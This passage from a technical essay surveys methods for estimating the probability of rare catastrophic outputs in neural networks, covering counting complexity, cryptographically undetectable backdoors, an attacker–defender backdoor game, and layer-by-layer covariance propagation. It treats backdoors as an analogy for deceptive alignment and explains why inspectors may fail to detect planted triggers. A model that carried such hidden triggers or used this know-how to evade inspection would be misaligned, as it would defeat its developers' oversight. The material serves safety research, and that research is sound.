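Stockmeyer's theorem also means that approximate counting would take polynomial time if P = NP, as the blog post *Stockmeyer's Approximate Counting Method* (2009) notes. Nobody knows whether the same is true of exact counting, and a theorem by Toda suggests that exact counting is far more powerful. Toda's theorem concerns the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of problem classes with NP at the first level. Solving an NP problem means deciding whether some x has a given property. At the second level, it means deciding whether there is some x such that a given property holds for every y, for example, whether there is a small change to the weights after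 which every input is safe. Each higher level adds another alternation between "some" and "every".

Toda proved that an efficient method for exact counting could be used to efficiently solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of problem classes in which each level contains the ones below it. According to Trevisan, approximate counting belongs at the third level. If exact and approximate counting were equally hard, the levels above the third would add no new problems, which most complexity theorists doubt.

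### When the structure of the event makes estimation easy

The results so far concern CNFs, which require many clauses to hold at once. A DNF (disjunctive normal form) formula is instead an OR of clauses, each of which is an AND. It could describe a model with several triggers, any one of which is enough to cause a catastrophe.

Exact counting is no easier for DNFs than for CNFs. The negation of a CNF is a DNF, so subtracting the DNF's count from the total number of assignments gives the CNF's count. *Scalable Algorithms for Approximate* (2026) notes that exact DNF counting is #P-complete. But in 1983 Karp and Luby found an efficient randomised method that estimates the count within any small relative error, however small p is.

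The version in Oveis Gharan's notes, which follows a later paper by Karp, Luby and Madras, begins with the fact that each trigger is easy to understand separately. If a trigger fixes j of the n input bits, exactly 2^(n−j) inputs set it off. Adding these numbers over all t triggers gives a total T, which counts an input twice if it sets off two triggers. The method then corrects for the double counting:

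1. Pick a trigger at random, with probability proportional to the number of inputs that set it off.
2. Pick a random input that sets it off, by fixing the j bits and flipping coins for the rest.
3. Record a success if no earlier trigger on the list responds to the same input.

Every input that sets off at least one trigger has exactly one first trigger, so the success rate multiplied by T estimates the number of such inputs. No input appears more than t times in the total, so the success rate is at least 1/t, and a success takes at most t tries on average.

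Suppose a model has three triggers, each requiring 40 particular bits, so that each has a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰. Then p is at most 2.7 × 10⁻¹². Ordinary sampling would take at least 37 trillion runs to reach a standard error of 10%, but the Karp–Luby method takes at most 200. Part of the reason is that the probability of an OR is at least as large as that of the likeliest trigger and at most t times as large, so knowing the separate probabilities already gives p to within a factor of t.

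The probability of an AND can be anything from zero up to the probability of its least likely part. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) imagines a catastrophe detector that fires only when three conditions hold together, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the detector fires with probability p = 10⁻¹⁸. ARC calculates that estimating each condition separately and multiplying the results takes about 3 million samples, while sampling the whole event would take about 10¹⁸. (Three million samples would produce only about one hit per condition, so a standard error of 10% on each would take about 300 million.) The saving depends on knowing that the conditions are independent. If two of them exclude each other, p is zero, and if all three always occur together, p is 10⁻⁶. A 3-CNF is hard because its clauses share variables and so can depend on one another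 in complicated ways.

Karp and Luby's method can estimate the probability of a CNF's negation, but subtracting that estimate from 1 to get the CNF's own probability, p, does not preserve relative accuracy. If p = 10⁻¹², the negation's probability is almost exactly 1, and a 1% error in it is ten billion times larger than p.

The method applies to more than formulas. According to lecture notes from Dartmouth, it needs the size of each set in a collection, a way to draw random members from each, and a quick way to count how many of the sets contain a given item. Oveis Gharan uses it to estimate the chance that a communications network splits apart when its links fail independently. The network splits when every link in some cut fails, where a cut is a set of links whose loss would divide the network. The event is therefore an OR of ANDs, but the number of cuts can be exponential. Karger's 1995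 solution uses ordinary sampling when the smallest cut is fairly likely to fail. Otherwise, the n⁴ smallest cuts, where n is the number of nodes, account for nearly all of the risk, and the DNF method can handle them.

How easy it is to tell that the count is above zero does not determine how easy the count is to approximate. Trevisan's notes give two more cases, 2-CNFs (formulas with at most two literals per clause) and perfect matchings (ways to pair off everyone in one group with someone in another, using only permitted pairs).

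| What is to be counted | Is the count above zero? | Count within a small relative error | Exact count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfying assignments of a 3-CNF | NP-hard | NP-hard | #P-hard |
| Satisfying assignments of a 2-CNF | Easy | NP-hard | #P-hard |
| Satisfying assignments of a DNF | Easy | Easy with coin flips | #P-hard |
| Perfect matchings between two groups | Easy | Easy with coin flips | #P-hard |

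A small p therefore does not by itself make estimation hard. Karp and Luby's method works because it is given a list of triggers, which a trained network does not come with. Any yes-or-no function of n bits has a DNF, but that DNF may have exponentially many clauses, and finding them may be as hard as the original problem.

### Estimating without coin flips

Sampling and the Karp–Luby method both use randomness, but most complexity theorists believe that P = BPP, which means that coin flips never make the difference between a yes-or-no problem that has an efficient solution and one that does not. The usual route to a proof is a pseudorandom generator. This is an efficient procedure that turns a short random seed into a long string that no reasonably small circuit can tell from true coin flips. If the seeds are short enough, a computer can go through all of them, run C∘M on each resulting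 string, and average the outputs. The result is a deterministic estimate of p with a small additive error. (Strictly, estimation requires a slightly stronger statement than P = BPP, one that covers problems in which the input comes with a promise.)

Such an estimate would miss rare events as easily as sampling does. Suppose the generator produces a list of R strings, and let a string's opening be its first few bits, with enough bits to allow 2R different openings. The list uses at most R of these, so at least R never occur. A network with a single ReLU can output 1 on one of the missing openings and 0 on everything else. Its true p is 1/(2R), but its average over the list is 0. To detect every event of probability p, the list therefore needs at least 1/(2p) strings, and going through them takes about as long as sampling.

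From the estimate, a developer would learn how often C∘M returned 1 on the list but not why, because the estimate's accuracy would come from the strings being representative. For this reason ARC does not count pseudorandom sampling as mechanistic, even though it is deterministic. ARC wants an estimator to deduce its answer from the network's structure. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that some such estimator can always do at least as well as sampling.

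In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the Alignment Research Center reports an algorithm of this kind for multilayer perceptrons (plain networks of fully connected layers). The algorithm uses the weights to estimate the average output on normally distributed inputs to within an additive error ε, with less computation than sampling. The error bound holds only on average over possible settings of the weights, so the error for an individual network may exceed it. Even with a small additive error, the estimate could not distinguish a p of 10⁻¹² from zero.

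## Whether typical or trained networks escape the worst case

Developers don't train engineering assistants to encode hard 3-CNF formulas, but this alone does not make the assistants' behavior easy to estimate, because a problem can be hard without being contrived. Nobody designs random 3-CNF formulas, for example, yet in more than twenty years nobody has found an efficient way to prove that a typical one has no solution.

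### Random formulas

Each clause of a random 3-CNF contains three variables chosen at random, each negated independently with probability 1/2. A fixed assignment violates any given clause with probability 1/8, so it satisfies all m clauses with probability (7/8)ᵐ. This is also the average of p over all such formulas, and it is easy to compute from m.

A random 3-CNF with n variables and m clauses has an expected 2ⁿ(7/8)ᵐ satisfying assignments. Above about 5.2 clauses per variable, this number shrinks towards zero as n grows, and random 3-CNFs are very probably unsatisfiable, according to *Sparser Random 3SAT Refutation Algorithms and the Interpolation Problem* (2013). For 1,000 variables and 10,000 clauses, the expected number is below 10⁻²⁷⁸, so an estimator that always answers "p = 0" will almost never be wrong.

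Certifying that p is zero may be hard even for typical formulas. A refutation algorithm must answer "unsatisfiable" for most random formulas and never for a satisfiable one. In 2002 Uriel Feige hypothesised that no efficient algorithm can do this when the number of clauses is a constant multiple of n, however large the constant. *Average-Case Complexity* describes his hypothesis as a stronger form of a worst-case theorem by Håstad. If P ≠ NP, Håstad's theorem implies that no efficient algorithm can always distinguish satisfiable 3-CNFs from those in which no assignment satisfies much more than 7/8 of the clauses. Most random formulas with enough clauses belong to the second group, and Feige conjectured that the problem stays hard even when that group is limited to them.

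The evidence for Feige's hypothesis is that the known methods need far more clauses. *How to refute a random CSP* (2015) records that efficient refutation works from about n^1.5 clauses, where n is the number of variables. From about n^1.4 clauses, a short proof of unsatisfiability usually exists, but nobody knows an efficient way to find it. For a million variables, these thresholds are roughly a billion and 250 million clauses, ignoring constants, while a formula with ten clauses per variable has only ten million. Chvátal and Szemerédi proved in 1988 that at such low densities, refutations by resolution (the style of proof behind most satisfiability solvers) are typically exponentially long. *Extended Formulation Lower Bounds for Refuting Random CSPs* (2019) cites similar lower bounds for sum-of-squares, a more powerful family of methods. These results don't rule out an entirely new method.

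The hypothesis depends on the word "never". Suppose someone picks a secret assignment and keeps only random clauses that it satisfies. Of the seven sign patterns allowed in each clause, four agree with the secret assignment at any given position, so the signs tend to match it. In a large formula, counting signs will nearly always reveal that the formula was built this way. *Optimal Testing for Planted Satisfiability Problems* (2014) points out that Feige's hypothesis does not rule out efficient tests of this kind, because the hypothesis is extremely sensitive to which errors a test may make.

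Random formulas are easy for an estimator that is allowed to be wrong about a few of them. But if it must stay within a fixed factor of p on every formula, an estimate of zero proves the formula unsatisfiable, and Feige's hypothesis implies that the estimator cannot be efficient even on most random formulas. A developer looking for a deceptive model can't ignore the exceptions, because the rare formula with a solution corresponds to the network that does something catastrophic.

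### Triggers that someone planted

A network may also come from someone who wants to plant a backdoor in it, a hidden mechanism that lets them change the model's behaviour with a trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to alter any application very slightly so that the classifier approves it.

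If the bank can only run the classifier, it has no efficient way to find out. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that the company can add such a backdoor to any model, and that nobody without the key can efficiently find any input on which the original and altered models differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. Such triggers are easy to check but hard to find, like an input that must contain the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored.

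The result for inspectors who can read the weights covers fewer models, namely classifiers built on random Fourier features (randomly chosen waves computed from the input) and ReLU networks with one hidden layer of random weights. No efficient inspector can distinguish a backdoored model of either kind from an honestly trained one, even with the training data. The proof for Fourier features assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The proof for ReLU networks assumes that it is hard to find a large group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph.

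Inspection therefore cannot always reveal a planted trigger. No efficient estimator of p can give reliably higher estimates for the backdoored networks than for the honest ones, because that would distinguish them, which the theorem rules out.

The theorem does not extend to today's large models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the theorem requires weights from a known random distribution, but nobody can write down the distribution of a pre-trained model's weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) proposes a backdoor for modern image classifiers but does not fully prove that it is undetectable, and suggests that a proof would probably need a mathematical description of trained weights. Other researchers have covered arbitrary networks and language models with indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently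 distinguish the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically. This obfuscation is still far too slow for practical use.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the theory to deep networks whose first layer is random, compresses the input and stays frozen during training, and whose later layers do not stretch or squash distances too much. The backdoor lets its owner pair any input with a different one that produces almost the same output. The distributions of honest and backdoored networks are so close that even unlimited computing time would barely help an inspector tell them apart. The paper also reports that, in one of the 2022 work's white-box constructions, an outsider without the key can efficiently find manipulations at least as strong as the key holder's.

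### A game between attacker and defender

A defender who can't judge a model on its own may still be able to judge it together with a suspicious input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turn this into a game about a class F of functions that output 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses an input distribution D and an original function f from F.
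2. A random draw from D fixes the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f on x*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input or f* with x*. The defender, who can read the function's full description, has to say which.

The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. The trigger must be random so that the attacker cannot know it when choosing f. Suppose each function in F outputs 1 on exactly one input. An attacker who knew x* in advance could choose the f that outputs 1 on x*, and an f* that outputs 1 on some other random input. In both cases the defender would see a function that outputs 1 on one input, along with an unrelated input, and could only guess which function it had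 been given.

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the VC dimension of F, which is the largest number of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. The defender can succeed with confidence approaching 1 exactly when ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. To do so, the defender draws a batch of about 1/(5ε) random inputs, labels them with the suspect function, and uses them to predict the output for the input being checked. The chance that a batch includes an input on which the attacker changed the function's output is at most about one in five. The defender repeats this with many batches and flags the input if most predictions disagree with the suspect function. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the proof bounds the chance of a wrong verdict at about 1.5%.

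Rarity makes sampling harder, but it helps this defender because an attacker who may change fewer inputs has fewer functions to choose from. However, the prediction method takes exponential time.

Christiano and colleagues prove that every efficiently learnable class of functions is also efficiently defendable. A class is efficiently learnable if a polynomial-time method can closely approximate any function in it from labelled random examples. But the class of all polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable, assuming that indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions (easy to compute, hard to reverse) exist. An efficient defender for this class does at most negligibly better than a coin flip. ReLU networks can simulate circuits gate by gate, so under the same assumptions no efficient defence works for all networks either.

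Decision trees can be defended without any learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If D is uniform, a random input reaches a particular leaf at depth k with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Suppose the original and backdoored trees disagree on x*, which reaches depth j in the original and depth k in the backdoored one. They then disagree on every input that matches x* on all the bits checked along either path, which is at least a fraction 2^−(j+k) of all inputs. If ε = 2⁻⁶⁰, at least one of the two depths must be 30 or more. In an original tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a one in a million chance of getting that deep, so the deep leaf is almost certainly in the backdoored tree. The defender runs the tree once and raises the alarm if the leaf is too deep.

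Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic, because it uses how the function computes its answer. They have few other examples, and they describe an obstacle that Thomas Read found. Read wrote a backdoored version of the formula "xₙ and xₙ₋₁" that differs from the original on exactly one input. On random inputs, every gate in the backdoored version still receives each possible combination of values at least an eighth of the time. Checking each gate for unusual activity would therefore miss the trigger, even though writing the backdoored formula more simply makes the trigger obvious.

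### Removing a trigger without finding it

Some defences work without detection. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares its defences to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see. Its simplest example is a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the defence picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the results. Because u is random, a fault at one particular input no longer decides the answer. Repeating this with fresh values of u and taking the majority answer makes errors rare.

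The same idea removes backdoors if the correct answers are regular enough. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove this for answers close to a linear function or a polynomial, and for some functions of bits, including shallow decision trees. In the linear case, the number of queries to the suspect model does not depend on the number of input dimensions, whereas training a replacement would take at least as many examples as there are dimensions. However, the method loses accuracy, and the loss grows with the number of dimensions.

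The method's security depends on the regularity of the task. The model can be arbitrarily malicious, provided that it is accurate on average, which the defender can check by sampling. Nobody has shown that proposing good engineering projects has this regularity, so the method offers little help with the assistant. It also makes answers safer without estimating p.

### From planted structure to learned structure

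Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive models, where f is a cooperative model, f* is a deceptive one, and x* is an input on which the deceptive model misbehaves. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* acknowledges that the theorems apply to deceptive models only as far as the analogy holds. A deceptive model's bad behaviour comes from its architecture and training data, not from an attacker who must cope with a random trigger. Christiano and colleagues therefore distrust defences based on learning, since a similar learning process would have produced the deception.

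Training by gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, does not involve a secret key that must be hidden. Christiano and colleagues think it unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything like their obfuscated circuits. They find it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in a looser sense, with workings too tangled for anyone to follow.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) makes part of the distinction precise by considering attackers who can influence training only through the labels on examples. If training on those examples installs the trigger rule, then training can learn the rule, and a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training. These attackers therefore can't install a rule that is too hard to learn.

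Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the rule depended on one secret position, the attacker's models followed it on new inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions were 85% to 93% accurate. When the rule mixed all 16 numbers using secret weights, accuracy on both sides stayed near 50%, the level expected by chance. The attacker's models had partly memorised their training examples but had not learned the rule.

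This is good evidence against the worry that ordinary training data could install a cryptographic lock, but much weaker evidence that trained networks are readable. Kaneko's defender starts with labelled examples of the trigger, while a developer worried about deception may have none. A rule can also be easy to learn from examples but hard to read from the weights, as with an obfuscated version of a simple program. And if a deceptive model misbehaves in 2032, it does so because of how it generalises to inputs unlike those in its training data, not because any training label specified that behaviour.

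Training also starts from random weights, which can contain hidden structure without any attacker. Bogdanov and colleagues show that honest networks of their restricted type also contain pairs of different inputs with almost identical outputs, and that no efficient method can find such a pair under standard cryptographic assumptions. But their number is easy to estimate, at least for the first layer, because nearly every random first layer almost cancels out about the same number of input changes, and a simple formula gives the average. This estimate depends on the first layer's weights being random. Training doesn't affect it in these networks because the first layer is frozen, but in most networks training changes every layer.

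No theorem shows that gradient descent avoids structure that is hard to read, or that it produces such structure in large models. Researchers could look for evidence by training networks in which a rare behaviour arises without anyone hiding it. They could measure the behaviour's probability p by brute force where p is large enough to make this feasible, and check whether estimates from the weights stay accurate as the networks grow. They could also compare a trained network with a deliberately obfuscated one that computes the same function. If estimators failed equally badly on both, knowing that nobody had obfuscated a network would give little reason to trust estimates of its behaviour. Success on small networks would be encouraging, but larger networks could still be harder to read.

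A proof of ARC's no-coincidence conjecture (roughly, that extremely improbable behaviour in a circuit always has a short, checkable explanation) would be relevant, though the explanation may still be hard to find. Christiano and colleagues would like to see versions of their game in which the defender also learns how the function was produced. In their circuit construction, a defender who had the attacker's key could easily spot the trigger, and they suggest that a full record of training might make a deceptive model's trigger similarly easy to spot.

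## Making a best guess about a problem too hard to solve

Mathematicians regularly estimate quantities that nobody can compute. For example, nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13). But number theorists have a formula for roughly how many lie below any number N, and they would be astonished if it were far off. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) ask whether the reasoning behind such formulas could become an explicit procedure that a computer could apply to prime numbers, circuits and eventually neural networks.

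### Multiply unless there is a reason not to

A random number x below N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N, but the probability that x and x + 2 are both prime is extremely hard to calculate. We can estimate it using the presumption of independence, which treats two events as unrelated until we find a reason to think otherwise. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 1/(ln N)², so we expect about N/(ln N)² twin-prime pairs below N.

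The rule gives the same answer for consecutive numbers, x and x + 1, but 2 and 3 are the only such pair of primes, because one of the two numbers is always even. For twin primes, x and x + 2, the rule's estimate is too low. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Accounting for divisibility by larger primes lowers the estimate somewhat, but the known corrections together raise it by about 30%.

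An estimate like this can be off simply by chance. The rule predicts about one twin-prime pair between 10,000 and 10,100, but finding none or several would not be surprising. An overlooked connection is more serious because it can overturn the whole estimate, and Christiano and colleagues stress that the probabilities their method produces don't account for this risk. For example, the method gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many pairs of consecutive integers that are both prime, until someone notices that one number in each pair is even.

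Fermat's last theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2, is a good test of such guesses because we now know the answer. For n = 4, the presumption of independence gives a 2.8% chance that a solution exists. Checking one small case and allowing for three connections changes this to 2.3%, 1.4%, 1.7% and then 2.2%, so the first guess was reasonable. For n = 3, the first guess is that solutions almost certainly exist. The estimate drops from 1 to 0 once we notice that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one, and there are no small ones to start from.

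Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, gives the number of correctly completed Sudoku grids as an example where the first guess is far worse. A grid has 27 rules, since each row, column and 3 × 3 subgrid must contain every digit from 1 to 9 once. Treating all 27 rules as independent gives an estimate of 0.00003 grids. Starting from grids whose subgrids are all correct, and treating only the row and column rules as independent, gives 15,218. The true number is about 6.67 × 10²¹.

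Nearly all of that gap comes from the connection between rows that run through the same three subgrids. When the subgrids are correct, each digit appears three times in those three rows, so if two of the rows are correct, the third must be too. If the rows were independent, the chance that all three are correct would be one in 44 million, but it is actually one in 50,400. The grid has six such groups, three of rows and three of columns. Using the correct figure for each group, and presuming independence only between groups, gives 6.66 × 10²¹, which is within 0.2% of the true count. This estimate still ignores many connections between rows and columns, but they barely affect the result. We can't tell in advance from the rule itself which connections will matter.

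Christiano and colleagues think the rule applies widely. Based on a sample of the 105 unsolved number theory problems listed on Wikipedia, they guessed that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than three-quarters. They caution against taking the figure too seriously because, without a formal definition of a valid argument, they can't rule out their own bias.

### Three estimates for a formula

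The Alignment Research Center uses 3-CNFs to show how an estimator might look for connections. The simplest estimate treats the clauses as independent and multiplies their probabilities, which gives (7/8)³ = 0.670 for the five-variable formula from earlier. This is higher than the true value of 0.625 because independence would imply that some assignments break two clauses at once, and none do.

The product can also be too low. If most variables appear without a "not", an assignment with many true variables is likely to satisfy all the clauses together, and one with few is likely to break several. ARC's next estimate therefore treats the clauses as independent only among assignments with the same number of true variables:

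1. For each m from 0 to n, find the fraction of assignments with exactly m true variables that satisfy each clause.
2. Multiply these fractions over all the clauses.
3. Average the results, weighting each m by (n choose m)/2ⁿ, the chance that a random assignment has m true variables.

Take the clause (x₁ or not x₃ or x₄). It fails when x₃ is true and the other two are false, which leaves m − 1 true variables to place among the remaining n − 3. So it fails with probability (n−3 choose m−1)/(n choose m). (ARC's post has a slip here. It gives (n−3 choose m−2)/(n choose m) as the chance that the clause holds, but that is the chance that all three of its parts are true, and one is enough.)

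For the five-variable formula this changes almost nothing, because five of its literals are positive and four are negated. The estimate is still 0.670. A lopsided formula shows the difference better. Take four variables and write a clause for every set of three, with no negations:

(a or b or c) and (a or b or d) and (a or c or d) and (b or c or d)

The formula holds exactly when at least two variables are true, which happens for 11 of the 16 assignments, so p = 0.6875. The simple product gives (7/8)⁴ = 0.586. In the refined version, the result is 0 when no variable is true and 1 when two or more are. When one variable is true, each clause holds three-quarters of the time, and multiplying gives (3/4)⁴ = 0.316. The weighted average is 0.767, which is slightly closer to p but too high instead of too low. The whole error comes from the assignments with one true variable, which always break exactly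 one clause. The formula therefore never holds for them, but multiplying gives 0.316 instead of 0.

An overall count of signs also misses a single unusual variable. Suppose a formula has 40 clauses, and one variable, x, appears in 20 of them, never negated. The simple product is (7/8)⁴⁰, or 0.0048. If x is true, those 20 clauses hold, and the other 20 all hold with probability (7/8)²⁰ = 0.069. If x is false, each of the 20 clauses containing x needs at least one of its other two literals to be true, so the probability that all 40 clauses hold is (3/4)²⁰ × (7/8)²⁰ = 0.0002. The average of the two cases is 0.035, about seven times the simple product.

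The same calculation works for any variable. If it appears a times without a negation and b times with one, the simple product needs multiplying by

r = ½[(8/7)ᵃ(6/7)ᵇ + (6/7)ᵃ(8/7)ᵇ]

This is about 7.2 for a = 20 and b = 0, and about 0.81 for a = b = 10, so a perfectly balanced variable lowers the estimate.

It is harder to combine the corrections for many variables, because the variables share clauses. ARC's third estimate, which it takes from Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), uses linear regression. It gives each variable's estimate a weight, and chooses the weights that minimise the average squared error over a reference class, a set of cases of which we treat our formula as a random member. Here the class contains every formula with the same variables in the same clauses, but with the signs chosen by coin flips. For this class, the best weights simply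 add up the corrections:

estimate = (simple product) × [1 + (r₁ − 1) + (r₂ − 1) + … + (rₙ − 1)]

ARC reports that the regression has a lower average squared error on random formulas than the method based on the number of true variables, but it can produce impossible answers. Take six variables, and require every three of them to include at least one that is true and one that is false. That takes 40 clauses, in which each variable appears ten times with a negation and ten times without. The formula has no solution, because at least three of the six variables must have the same value. The simple product is 0.0048, and the regression's answer is −0.0006. The regression is closer to the true value of zero, but a probability cannot be negative. One could round negative answers up to zero or use a different kind of regression, but ARC expects any such fix to sacrifice some other desirable property,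 and which property to sacrifice depends on what the estimate is for.

### Right on average

The guarantee for these estimates applies to the reference class, not to any particular formula. If x appears in 20 clauses and each of its signs is chosen by a fair coin flip, the average of r is exactly 1, because the formulas for which the simple product is too low balance those for which it is too high. The simple product is therefore right on average over formulas with random signs.

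The version that counts true variables is exactly right on average over a different class, in which each clause keeps its signs but gets three new variables at random. The four-variable formula belongs to both classes, whose averages are 0.586 and 0.767. The classes hold different facts about the formula fixed and treat the rest as random, and neither class is the correct one.

An average can even be a value that no member of the class could have. For random formulas with 1,000 variables and 10,000 clauses, the average of p is about 10⁻⁵⁸⁰. But p for any one formula is either 0 or at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10⁻³⁰¹), the value for a single satisfying assignment, so the estimate is wrong for every formula in the class.

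A simpler example is ARC's function on N inputs that may have one hidden input. Suppose the chance that it has one is ½, and no efficient method can tell whether it does. (ARC thinks some distribution of 3-CNFs probably behaves like this.) A reasonable estimate of p is then 1/(2N), although p is always either 0 or 1/N.

The estimate 1/(2N) is never exactly right, but it works well for totals. Across a thousand such functions, the estimates add up to 500/N, and the true total is typically within about 3% of that. The estimate is much less informative about a single function, which is the situation developers face when they have one assistant to deploy. If the hidden input exists, the estimate is off by a factor of only two, which is excellent by the standard of relative error. If it doesn't exist, p is zero and no positive estimate meets that standard. Even so, developers may prefer 1/(2N)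 to a confident estimate of zero.

Choosing the right class to average over matters more than calculating the average exactly. The average number of solutions across random formulas is a sensible guess for a formula drawn at random, but a bad guess if somebody picked that same formula because it had many solutions. Similarly, ARC points out that even an exact catastrophe rate for networks with random weights would be a terrible estimate for a trained network.

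### Pushing a distribution through a network

A formula comes with a list of clauses whose probabilities can be multiplied, but in a network the estimator first has to find something to multiply. ARC imagines a catastrophe detector that turns each proposed action into a list of numbers and flags the action only if the list is too large in 20 specific directions at once. If we could find the model features that produce each of these, and each was active 1% of the time, we would estimate p at (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰. Like the estimate for ARC's detector with three one-in-a-million conditions, this one depends on independence. If one shared cause activated all 20 features together, p would be 1%, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of 10³⁸.

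Finding such features by hand won't work for a large network, so ARC considers a procedure that goes through the layers in order. It describes the inputs with a simple type of distribution, works out what the first layer does to that distribution, and replaces the result with the closest distribution of the same type. It repeats this for each remaining layer, then uses the final distribution to estimate the probability that the last layer outputs 1.

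The best-known version uses Gaussians (bell curves in many dimensions). A Gaussian needs only a mean for each unit and a covariance for each pair of units, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. Christiano and colleagues call this method covariance propagation. Here is how it goes for the small network that computes the five-variable formula:

1. Each input is a coin flip, with a mean of ½ and a variance of ¼. Replace it with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance.
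2. Each clause unit adds and subtracts three inputs. The total has a mean of −½ and a variance of ¾. The totals for the second and third clauses have a covariance of −½, because they use x₂ and x₅ with opposite signs. For the other two pairs it is −¼. Everything so far is exact.
3. The ReLU turns negative totals into 0. If the total were Gaussian, the average result would be 0.15. The true average is 0.125, because the total is always a whole number.
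4. The output unit starts from 1 and subtracts the three clause units. By the Gaussian calculation, this gives a mean of 0.55 and a variance of 0.23.
5. The last ReLU turns this into an average output of 0.58.

The true p is 0.625, so the method is about as accurate as the simple product, which was too high by a similar amount. The method never uses the fact that the network came from a formula.

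We use a Gaussian because it has the highest entropy of all the distributions with given means and covariances, so choosing it adds the fewest assumptions. We usually don't know how the real distribution differs from it. This choice also extends the presumption of independence, since we account for how pairs of units are related and presume that larger groups have no further connections until we find one. A more elaborate method, cumulant propagation, also tracks connections within some of those larger groups. Christiano and colleagues say that, on small random circuits and shallow networks, covariance propagation often gives much more reasonable answers than tracking means alone, but they give no figures.

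Rare events are harder to estimate than averages. When a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1 passes through a ReLU, the output exceeds 3 about 1.35 times in a thousand. A Gaussian with the same mean (0.40) and standard deviation (0.58) as the output puts that chance at about four in a million, which is more than 300 times too low after just one layer. It also puts a quarter of its weight below zero, where a ReLU's output can never be.

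This happens because "closest" usually means closest for typical inputs. Matching the mean and covariance minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution approximates another, which is itself an average. ARC has the same problem with a version that represents each layer as a sum of independent features and learns those features from the layer before. A "lethality" feature might be very informative about catastrophes but almost useless for describing ordinary inputs, so the procedure would probably drop it. ARC lists finding a better measure among that approach's main open questions.

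### Where working layer by layer breaks down

ARC thinks the layer-by-layer framework has two basic flaws that more accurate distributions would not fix, and illustrates the first with a network that Thomas Read devised. Let h be a complicated function that outputs 0 or 1 about equally often and looks random. The network's first layer takes x and passes on both x and y = h(x). The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the result equals y.

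The output is always 1, but h is too complicated for the estimator to represent how y depends on x. After the first layer, the estimator therefore treats y as a coin flip unrelated to x. At the second layer, it treats h(x) as another coin flip. Two unrelated coin flips agree half the time, so it estimates p at 0.5.

The estimator makes the same approximation twice and treats the two errors as unrelated. If it compared the layers, it could detect that both depend on h(x), treat that value as a single coin flip, and get the right answer without analyzing h. ARC concludes that an estimator has to model all the layers together.

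Modelling them together leads to the second flaw. An activation is the value a unit takes when the network runs. Some combinations of activations can't occur on any input. In Read's network, for example, y never differs from h(x). Should an estimator's distribution give any weight to impossible combinations?

Suppose a network computes some value twice and causes a catastrophe only if the two results differ. They never differ, so the probability of catastrophe, p, is zero, but an estimator that failed to recognize this would give catastrophe some chance. ARC warns that for networks that check themselves in such ways, the estimate could be completely unrelated to what the network does.

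Now suppose that every combination the estimator allows comes from a real input. The estimator then in effect describes a distribution over inputs, and its answer is the exact catastrophe rate for that distribution. This rules out reasonable guesses. For the function that may or may not have one hidden input, the answer can be above zero only if the distribution includes the hidden input. Finding that input is hard by assumption, so the estimator will generally have to answer 0, and never the reasonable guess of 1/(2N).

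ARC suggests getting around this problem by giving up on a full distribution. An estimator could keep only summary figures, such as means and covariances. These figures might not fit any possible distribution, but that would be acceptable as long as nobody knows of a specific contradiction in them. This is still a direction for research.

### Properties that are hard to have together

Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have. The estimate of a constant should be that constant, and the estimate of a sum should be the sum of the estimates. If someone supplies a proof that a quantity can't be negative, its estimate shouldn't be negative. Adding irrelevant arguments shouldn't change the estimate, and neither should repeating or reordering relevant ones. Finally, the estimator should follow the presumption of independence. In 2022 they knew of no estimator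 with all six properties.

Covariance propagation shows how the properties get in one another's way. A network with a million units has about 500 billion pairs, so a fast estimator would track only the covariances that some advice marks as important, and presume that the rest are zero. Suppose X, Y and Z each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the advice gives a covariance of 0.9 for X with Y and for Y with Z, but leaves out X with Z. With zero in the gap, the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² comes out as

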